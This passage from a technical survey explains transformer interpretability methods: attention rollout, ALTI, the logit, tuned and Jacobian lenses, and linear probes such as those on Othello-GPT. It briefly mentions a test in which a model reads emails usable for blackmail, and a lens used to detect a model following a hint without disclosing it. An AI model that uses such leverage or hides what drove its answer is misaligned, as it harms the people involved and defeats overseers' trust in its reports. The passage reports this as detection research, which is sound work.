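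Scoring tokens by the length of their vectors ignores direction. If one token adds (5, 1) and another adds (−2, 0), the output is (3, 1), and the second token gets 28% of the credit even though its vector points away from the output. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead score each vector by how close it is to the output, and give zero to any vector farther from the output than the origin is. In this example the first token gets all the credit, which is arguably too generous, since the second token did change the result.

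Their method, ALTI, then multiplies these scores across layers, as rollout does. To test it, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the words it ranked highest, or kept only those words, and measured the change in the model's prediction. ALTI beat the other attribution methods in every combination of three BERT-like models and four datasets, narrowly on short sentences and clearly on long reviews. ALTI still assumes that contributions multiply across layers, and it still omits the MLPs. Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), covers the whole layer, including the MLP, by setting a token's value vector to zero and measuring how much the layer's outputs change.

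Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout also ignores which class is being explained. For a picture of a dog and a cat, it gives the same map for the "dog" score as for the "cat" score. Their alternative starts from the score of the chosen class and divides it backwards among the inputs of each component, including MLPs, keeping the total the same at each layer. It multiplies the resulting relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, drops negative values, averages over heads, adds the identity, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier methods at segmenting images, finding pixels whose removal changes the prediction, and finding passages of text that people had marked as decisive. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026),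 rollout and this kind of relevance propagation have become the two standard attribution methods for transformers.

A later version from Chefer's group, known as GAE, drops the relevance calculation and weights attention by its gradient alone. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, asked what the multiplication through depth contributes to it. With weighted attention $B_l$ at each layer, two layers give

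$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2 B_1 .$$

In a 12-layer vision transformer run on 5,000 images, the average entry of $B$ was only 0.00002. If every entry were that size, the products of two layers would total about 2% of the single-layer terms. Simply adding up the $B_l$ gave nearly identical results when Cui and Fan removed image patches in order of importance.

The multiplication therefore has almost no effect in this model. This may help, because the gradient at one layer already includes the effects of all later layers, and multiplying by the later terms counts those effects again. But the sum keeps only the classifying token's direct attention to each position, so the indirect routes through other positions, which rollout was designed to trace, contribute almost nothing. GAE's good results are therefore poor evidence for rollout's central assumption. Cui and Fan also built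 a toy model with large inputs in which the products dominated, so the approximation isn't guaranteed to hold in other models.

### A predicted collapse that doesn't happen

Plain rollout also predicts that if two rows of $R$ are nearly the same, the model's internal vectors at those two positions will be nearly the same mixture of inputs. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart the rows are, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some pair has no nonzero entries in the same column. In the two-token example it is 0.45.

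The coefficient of a product can't exceed the product of the layers' coefficients, which are 0.6 and 0.75 in the example, so adding a layer can't raise the coefficient of the product. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while the R² of the predictions was about 0.69 at both depths. This doesn't yet contradict rollout, because these models average all their tokens before predicting, so they could work even if the tokens were identical.

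DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision model, is a harder case. It keeps a separate vector for each image patch, and these vectors are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating their depth. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) reports that the model's rollout, averaged over 512 images, has a coefficient of 0.0022. By that measure, every patch should hold almost the same mixture of the input, and pixel-level tasks should be impossible. Single images can have higher coefficients because averaging smooths out differences between images, but Rola's upper bound for single images averages only 0.065.

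Something that rollout omits must keep the patches distinct. Rola didn't isolate the cause, but lists the value projections, the MLPs, normalization and the residual weight as candidates. Rollout fixes the residual weight at one half, whereas DINOv2 sets it with learned factors. This difference alone could matter a great deal. If the second token in the two-token example split its attention equally in each of 24 layers, the coefficient would be 0.001 with rollout's weights, but 0.08 with weights of 0.2 for attention and 0.8 for the residual. An MLP can also enlarge a small difference between two vectors, whereas averaging with attention weights never increases the largest difference.

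### What rollout is still good for

Biccari and colleagues use attention rollout only to describe how attention alone would mix the tokens. They say it is neither a causal explanation nor a faithful attribution for the whole model. Rollout can still reflect the effects of training. In their trained models, some variables contributed noticeably more to the mixture than others, while in randomly initialized models all contributed nearly equally.

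The shares are a poor guide to which variables matter for the prediction. Biccari and colleagues compared them with scores from a gradient-based approximation to SHAP, a widely used attribution method. On average, the two methods agreed on 50% to 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, but their scores were almost uncorrelated across all 72 variables.

Researchers still use rollout to draw heatmaps. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) uses it to locate objects in video, after changing the normalization and giving more weight to heads that attend strongly to the image. The evidence that such maps reflect the model's decisions depends heavily on the test. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested heatmaps for models that classify defects on semiconductor wafers.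 They blanked out the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measured the model's average confidence, where a lower score means a better heatmap. Rollout on a small vision transformer scored 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on three other models. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the models reversed.

RISE, a black-box method that measures how a model's output changes under random masks, scored about 0.1 on all four models in the blanking test. But RISE needed 4,000 masked runs per image, while rollout needs one ordinary run and no gradients. Rollout is therefore a reasonable quick first check of where attention could have carried information, provided someone then removes the highlighted tokens and checks whether the output changes.

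## Reading intermediate layers with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Attention rollout estimates which tokens a vector's information came from, while lenses are used to find out what that information is. A lens applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. If "spider" ranks first at layer 22, the stream there is presumably related to spiders. How reliable this reading is depends on what the lens does to the stream before applying the unembedding.

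### Three formulas

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose and colleagues followed with the tuned lens in 2023. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. With $h_l$ for the residual stream at layer $l$ and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the three are:

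$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logit lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)\\
\text{tuned lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)\\
\text{Jacobian lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The logit lens has nothing to fit. For the tuned lens, training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ until the lens matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The matrix in the Jacobian lens is an average of derivatives:

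$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the stream at layer $l$ and token position $t$. The average is over prompts, positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used in most of their experiments, they took derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last sometimes added noise.

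*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens if $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The logit lens therefore needs the layers to share coordinates, while the tuned and Jacobian lenses use a separate map for each layer, which allows a concept's direction to change with depth.

The tuned lens doesn't need linear propagation either, only some affine function of the stream that predicts the output well. The Jacobian lens relies on linear propagation in two ways. It uses one matrix, $J_l$, in place of derivatives that differ between prompts and positions, and it multiplies that matrix by the whole of $h_l$, although a derivative describes only small changes. Unlike Golden's matrices, which are each exact for a single input, $J_l$ is the same for every input and is always an approximation.

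*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, compares the logit and Jacobian lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Continuing it with "eight legs" requires identifying the animal as a spider, a word that isn't in the prompt. With the logit lens, the lower layers give filler such as "been" and "not", "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25.

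### Where the logit lens fails

On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens's predictions approach the model's final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. The lens works less well on some other models. When Belrose and colleagues tried it on a passage with GPT-Neo 2.7B, they got nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible continuation.

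The lens can mislead even when its output looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the top token changes between layers, the model may have revised its prediction, or the lens's bias may have shrunk.

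Such failures can occur even when layers share the same coordinates. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, which after normalization are the logits of tokens A and B. If the stream at layer 20 is (1, 2) and later layers always add (2, 0), the final stream is (3, 2) and the model predicts A. The logit lens leaves out the later writes and predicts B, even though both coordinates have kept their meaning. Adding (2, 0) before the unembedding would correct the error, and the tuned lens includes $b_l$ for this purpose.

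Belrose and colleagues also looked for drift in the coordinates by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how much the residual stream varies in each direction and which directions vary together. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices are less alike the farther apart the layers are, and the last layer's matrix differs sharply from those before it. This is indirect evidence of drift, because a layer that writes a new feature changes the covariance even if existing features keep their directions.

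### The tuned lens and its causal tests

Training the tuned lens for a whole model takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. In tests on 16.4 million tokens, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, and much less bias.

The tuned lens is also a better test of whether layers share coordinates than the covariances are. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked at nearby layers with only a small increase in loss. The increase was larger between layers with less similar covariances, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase and the similarity. Neighbouring layers therefore nearly share coordinates, and the agreement weakens with distance.

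A trained map might predict well from information that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal from the stream most changed the lens's output, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They then removed the same directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens also influenced the model.

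They also checked whether the lens and the model responded in the same way to a change in the stream. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the stream along the lens's ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another input. The change in the lens's prediction resembled the change in the model's prediction most closely at later layers, and the resemblance was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

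A lens can pass both tests without showing what the residual stream currently represents. Suppose a tuned lens maps the direction for "spider" straight to "eight". Removing that direction would lower the probability of "eight" in both the lens's and the model's output, so the two would agree, but "spider" would never appear in the readout.

Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of skipping in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out that the question was about a colour, then that it concerned Mars, then that the answer was red. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. With the tuned lens, "red" was already the top token at layer 38 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth) and remained the top token in later layers.

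They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix hardly changed anything: without the constant $b_l$, the tuned lens made nearly the same predictions as the logit lens. The constant is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's advantage at those depths is not evidence of drifting coordinates. Starting training from the identity matrix, as Belrose and colleagues do, may make this result more likely.

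### What the Jacobian lens recovers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a hidden concept, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover two-step facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, planned rhymes and misspelled words. The score depends on how highly a lens ranks the hidden concept at its best layer, and a lens that always ranks it first scores 1.

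The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes. Those readings came from a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the hidden concept.

The order is reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a merit because they want to know what the model is computing rather than what it will output.

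The usefulness of the Jacobian lens depends strongly on depth:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Comparison with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | The two lenses' vectors for the same token are nearly perpendicular |
| 38–58% | Hidden concepts begin to appear | Cosine similarity rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but the top tokens rarely match |
| 62–92% | Hidden concepts | The logit lens starts to find them too, and the readouts converge |
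| Last few layers | The next token | The lenses agree |

The table suggests that coordinates are roughly shared over the later part of the network. It is weaker evidence about the early part, because the Jacobian lens's own vectors may be wrong there. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether early layers lack content that the lens could identify or whether the lens fails to read content that is there. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-Lens, which gives cleaner readings of earlier layers by changing how the derivatives are calculated to limit the build-up of errors. At least some of the noise in the Jacobian lens's early readings therefore seems to come from the lens itself.

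Another experiment suggests a possible reason for this. When Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries, the residual stream varied smoothly with the blend in earlier layers, but from layer 38 onwards it stayed close to its value for one country or the other. A Jacobian that starts in an early layer has to summarize this abrupt switch with a single matrix.

Even in the middle layers, the lens captures only a small part of the stream. It supplies one vector for each vocabulary token, the matching row of $W_U J_l$. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested how much a small number could reproduce. About 25 vectors at a time did better than random directions, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

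The lens also can't name a concept that has no token of its own. For example, in a test where Sonnet 4.5 reads emails it could use for blackmail, the readout contains the fragment "black". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this restriction to single tokens among the lens's main limitations.

### Derivatives and regression

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both apply one linear map per layer, but their results differ. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. The tuned lens uses regression to predict the final stream from the current one, so it includes whatever later layers usually compute from the current contents. The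 Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of slightly increasing a concept. Nanda argues that such a slight change is too small to trigger that further computation, so the derivative captures only what the current stream already contains.

A small example supports the conclusion, but for a different reason. Let $x$ be the strength of "spider" in the residual stream, which is 3 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. A later MLP writes $\max(0, x - 1)$ along the direction for "eight", so the strength of "eight" is 2 in spider contexts and 0 elsewhere. Regression fits this perfectly with a slope of 2/3, and a lens built on it shows "eight" as soon as "spider" is present. The derivative of the MLP's output is 1 in spider contexts and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.01. When $x$ is 3, the averaged derivative gives "eight" a score of only 0.03, while "spider" keeps its score of 3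 because the residual connection passes it along with a derivative of 1.

Here the averaging removes "eight". A derivative taken only in spider contexts would have kept it, however small the change. Gurnee and colleagues consider the averaging essential, because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its particular use in that prompt. But averaging over ten prompts was enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both older lenses.

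The difference between the methods also depends on how features are distributed. If $x$ were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the regression slope and the average derivative would both be 0.16. Stein's lemma guarantees that they match whenever the inputs are normally distributed and the function is reasonably smooth. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, with correction terms for activations that aren't normally distributed. A feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong, like "spider" here, has a distribution that is very far from normal.

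A regression on a single position can also mix in the effects of other positions. For example, if the words around "spider" also help the model predict "eight", the regression coefficients for the "spider" position will include some of their effect. The derivative with respect to that position excludes their separate contributions.

### How much comes from future tokens

Another advantage of the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, unrelated to coordinates, is that its average includes effects on later tokens. Nanda's example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball". Models seem to retrieve "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before anything in the sentence indicates that a sport will follow. The logit lens scores candidates only for the token right after "Jordan", where "basketball" would be an odd choice. The Jacobian lens also counts the effect on the probability of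 "basketball" a few words later.

Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of their lens that measure only the effect on the current position, and describe the results as fairly consistent across versions. But Nanda concludes from the same comparison that the single-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that including future tokens explains the rest of the original lens's advantage.

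If so, most of the measured gain comes from asking a broader question, and only a little from correcting for drift. But the scores may understate the benefit of the correction, because they use only each lens's best layer. Hidden concepts often remain in the stream until late layers, where the logit lens works well, so a lens that found the same concept much earlier would not score higher for it. Nanda reports that, in the Anthropic researchers' experience, the single-position version reads the late-middle layers better than the logit lens.

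### Swapping one concept for another

A readout alone can't show that the model uses the concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the stream. For "spider" and "ant", they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute the stream's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swap the two numbers and write them back:

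$$h' = h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

If the stream has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swaps along the older lenses' vectors worked substantially less often. Deleting a concept's Jacobian lens vector also changed the output about twice as much as deleting its vector for either older lens.

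In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the answer from the concept. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the concept swap instead inserts the answer directly. This could happen if the vector for "France" overlaps with the one for "Paris", and the vector for "China" with the one for "Beijing", because exchanging the countries would then also exchange the capitals.

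A further experiment compared the lens vectors with other ways of representing the same concept. For each hidden concept, the researchers averaged the residual stream over several prompts that imply it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. Lens vectors explained only 10 to 15% of the resulting vector's variance. Swapping just that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of questions.

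The swaps work less well when the same vector is used for many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or number words in 16 types of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. They got the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap, and swaps of number words failed most often.

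Changing a concept's lens vector doesn't change everything the model does with that concept. When asked to name an author who wrote in the same language as a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named García Márquez, but after a swap from Spanish to French it named Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage after the swap, it still wrote in Spanish. The model must also represent the language in a form that the swap didn't change, so a direction found for a feature may not be its only representation.

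These experiments provide little evidence about whether changes propagate linearly. A trial counts as a success if the right answer ranks first, whether or not the effect is proportional to the change. In the test with many types of question, the researchers also applied the swap throughout a band of layers, so the change didn't have to persist through those layers on its own.

### Replications and a failure on GPT-2

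Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They reproduced the results for translation and misspelled words. For two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept, so in this model they couldn't rule out that the concept's vector was simply inserting the answer. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker.

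Smaller models have given mixed results. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, applies the Anthropic team's six prompt sets to a small open model and finds that the Jacobian lens outperforms the logit lens on all six, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 for misspelled words. An independent test on GPT-2 found the reverse when it compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and it was better by only one rank at the remaining layer.

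Going from 30 sequences to 150 hardly changed the result, so too little data doesn't explain it. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the right token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so a few positions with extreme values can evidently distort an average of Jacobians. Even with those positions left out, the logit lens still ranked the right token far higher.

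The Jacobian lens was worse at next-token prediction on GPT-2. This doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who found the same in Sonnet 4.5. The lens was also worse at predicting the token at each of the next five positions, which is harder to reconcile with their account because its average includes effects on later tokens. But neither test looked for hidden concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The results are good evidence that the Jacobian lens is not a better choice for every model and purpose, but they don't show whether it could find hidden concepts in GPT-2.

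A Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B also gave disappointing results in a practical test, which was to detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, where guessing would give about 0.5. A baseline that only counted the words in the transcript, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 0.690, so the lens's lead was smaller than the margin set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.59, so it did not produce many false alarms. The results fit Nanda's expectation that the lens will be better at suggesting hypotheses about a model than at confirming them.

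### Stable directions in a nonlinear model

If everything after layer $l$ were linear, every prompt would give the same Jacobian. A regression on the whole stream would recover the same map as the derivative, and a Jacobian lens limited to the current position and given the right constant would reproduce that map's contribution exactly. But Ostrow and colleagues found that individual Jacobians in trained models differ greatly from their average. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens also give different results through most of Sonnet 4.5.

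The Jacobian lens can still work because averaging over contexts keeps the effects common to all of them. Suppose adding a direction $s$ raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context, while adding a direction $u$ raises the score of "fight" by 1 in half of them and lowers it by 1 in the others. Averaging keeps the effect of $s$ and cancels that of $u$, so the lens will read "spider" correctly no matter how much the effect of $u$ depends on context.

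The success of an averaged linear map is therefore evidence that some directions are stable across contexts, but not that the model is linear. This stability is still a substantial finding, because a vector computed from a thousand unrelated prompts can identify a concept in a new prompt. The swaps show that later layers often use that vector to reach an answer.

The evidence covers directions tied to single words, mostly in the middle and later layers, and these account for a small share of the variance. It also concerns average effects. A direction could have a positive average effect on a token's score by raising it strongly in some contexts and doing nothing in the rest. To distinguish this from a stable effect, researchers would have to compare the direction's effect across individual prompts before averaging.

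## Linear probes

Lenses describe the residual stream in words from the model's vocabulary. With a linear probe, researchers can look for any feature they can label, such as a word's part of speech or the position on a game board, by training the probe on labelled examples. This training is also the method's weak point, because a probe may learn to compute a feature that the model never computed.

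### How researchers train and test a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, were among the first to probe the inner layers of neural networks. They recorded the activations $h$ of a layer in an image classifier for many images and trained a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict each image's label from $h$. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network, so Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples left out of its training.

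In ResNet-50, an image network with residual connections like a transformer's, the probe's error was 94% after the first residual layer, 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use a layer's information about the image. The error fell because later layers hold that information in a more usable form. They can't hold more of it than earlier layers, since each layer computes its output from the one before.

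A probe can score well even if training didn't create the feature it detects. Passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights for comparison.

### Why probes are linear

Recall the example of grammatical agreement, in which $x$ and $y$ are +1 or −1 for the number of the verb and the subject, and the stream has no direction for agreement. But a nonlinear probe with two ReLU neurons can compute

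$$\max(0,\, x - y) + \max(0,\, y - x),$$

which is 0 when subject and verb agree and 2 when they don't. The probe would be right every time, and a researcher might conclude that the model had already worked out agreement at that layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state the general problem. If the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task.

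Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. For a probe that labels words with one of 45 parts of speech, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers.

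| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was barely better than the linear probe at real tags but far better at arbitrary ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Its mistakes are consistent with this. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining two separate cues, the final "s" and the capital letter, which suggests a proper noun. Linear probes memorize too, since theirs reached 71.2% on arbitrary tags, and shrinking the MLP made it much more selective. Linearity is therefore one of several ways to limit a probe, though it needed the least tuning.

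Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identities, which are easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A random tag is a function of word identity, which the activations contain, so the activations can also contribute to that success. The paper's prompt-based probe got 74% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

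A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. All 50 probes beat it, so they were detecting more than position.

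### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over linear and nonlinear probes concerns a model that plays a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was a move, such as "A4", and the model received no information about the board or the rules. (It has eight layers, not seven as Lee and colleagues count.)

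The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed all the games that began with just one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

Legal moves depend on the whole board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, hardly better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. MLP probes reduced the error to 1.7%. On the random network, MLP probes were still wrong about a quarter of the time, so they couldn't have been working out the board from the list of moves on their own. The natural conclusion was that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

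Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
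| MLP: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and finds that the linear probe works even on a single-layer model.

The 75% accuracy for colours is close to what a probe would score with no information about colour. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right 53% + 23.5% ≈ 76% of the time. As with agreement, an MLP probe can work out colour by multiplying whose disc it is by whose turn it is. The comparison with the random network couldn't reveal this, because it showed only that the probe couldn't compute colour entirely by itself. The trained model had already done most of the computation,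 leaving the probe only the last step.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. To flip a disc, they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" on that square to the residual stream at several layers, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Using the directions for "empty" to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

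Other parts of the model fit the same account. Some attention heads attend only to every second move, and so to only one player's moves. The model tracks empty squares even more simply. First-layer heads record which moves the players have made, using a direction almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86).

Late in the game, however, the model often settles on the legal moves before the layer where probes can first read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler rules for nearly full boards, although editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game.

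An encoding can appear nonlinear because of the feature a researcher chose to look for. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and use gravity as an example. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a model stored that square in one neuron, the encoding would be linear in squared distance but would look nonlinear to someone looking for distance.

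The linearity hypothesis is harder to refute because researchers can choose which features to probe for. When a linear probe fails, they can try another feature, and a long enough search will probably find one that works. In the Othello model, "mine or yours" is a convincing replacement for "black or white" because it is equally simple, the rules treat both players alike, and adding its directions to the model's activations changed the model's moves as predicted. A feature chosen only for its probe score would need the same kind of support.

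### Facts that a linear map recovers, and facts that it doesn't

Changing the feature doesn't always help. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts with a subject and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They asked whether one affine map per relation could turn the stream at the subject's last token, $s$, into the final vector from which the model predicts the object, $o$:

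$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W$ by averaging the Jacobian of the model's own computation at eight example subjects, rather than training it like a probe. The term $b$ makes up the difference between the linear prediction and the model's output. The Jacobian understates how much the output changes, which they link to normalization. The factor $\beta$ (2.25 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J) corrects for this.

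A map counts as faithful for a subject if it gives the same top token as the model. This has to hold for subjects beyond the eight examples, because a matrix with enough columns can send any small set of subjects to any set of answers. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. No linear method reached 6% faithfulness for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. Maps tended to do worst on relations whose answers are people or companies, which have very many possible answers.

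Hernandez and colleagues then used an approximate inverse of $W$ to edit the model's output. To make the model name the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument, they computed the change in $s$ that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". Such edits tended to work better for relations with more faithful maps (a correlation of 0.84), and they succeeded more often than faithfulness alone would suggest.

A failed map is evidence against a linear account of the whole route from subject to answer, which combines linear encoding with linear propagation. It is weaker evidence against linear encoding alone, because the model might retrieve the chief executive's name in a later layer. In that case, the subject's vector would not yet contain the name, so the name could not be decoded from it, linearly or otherwise.

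### Frequency in the training data

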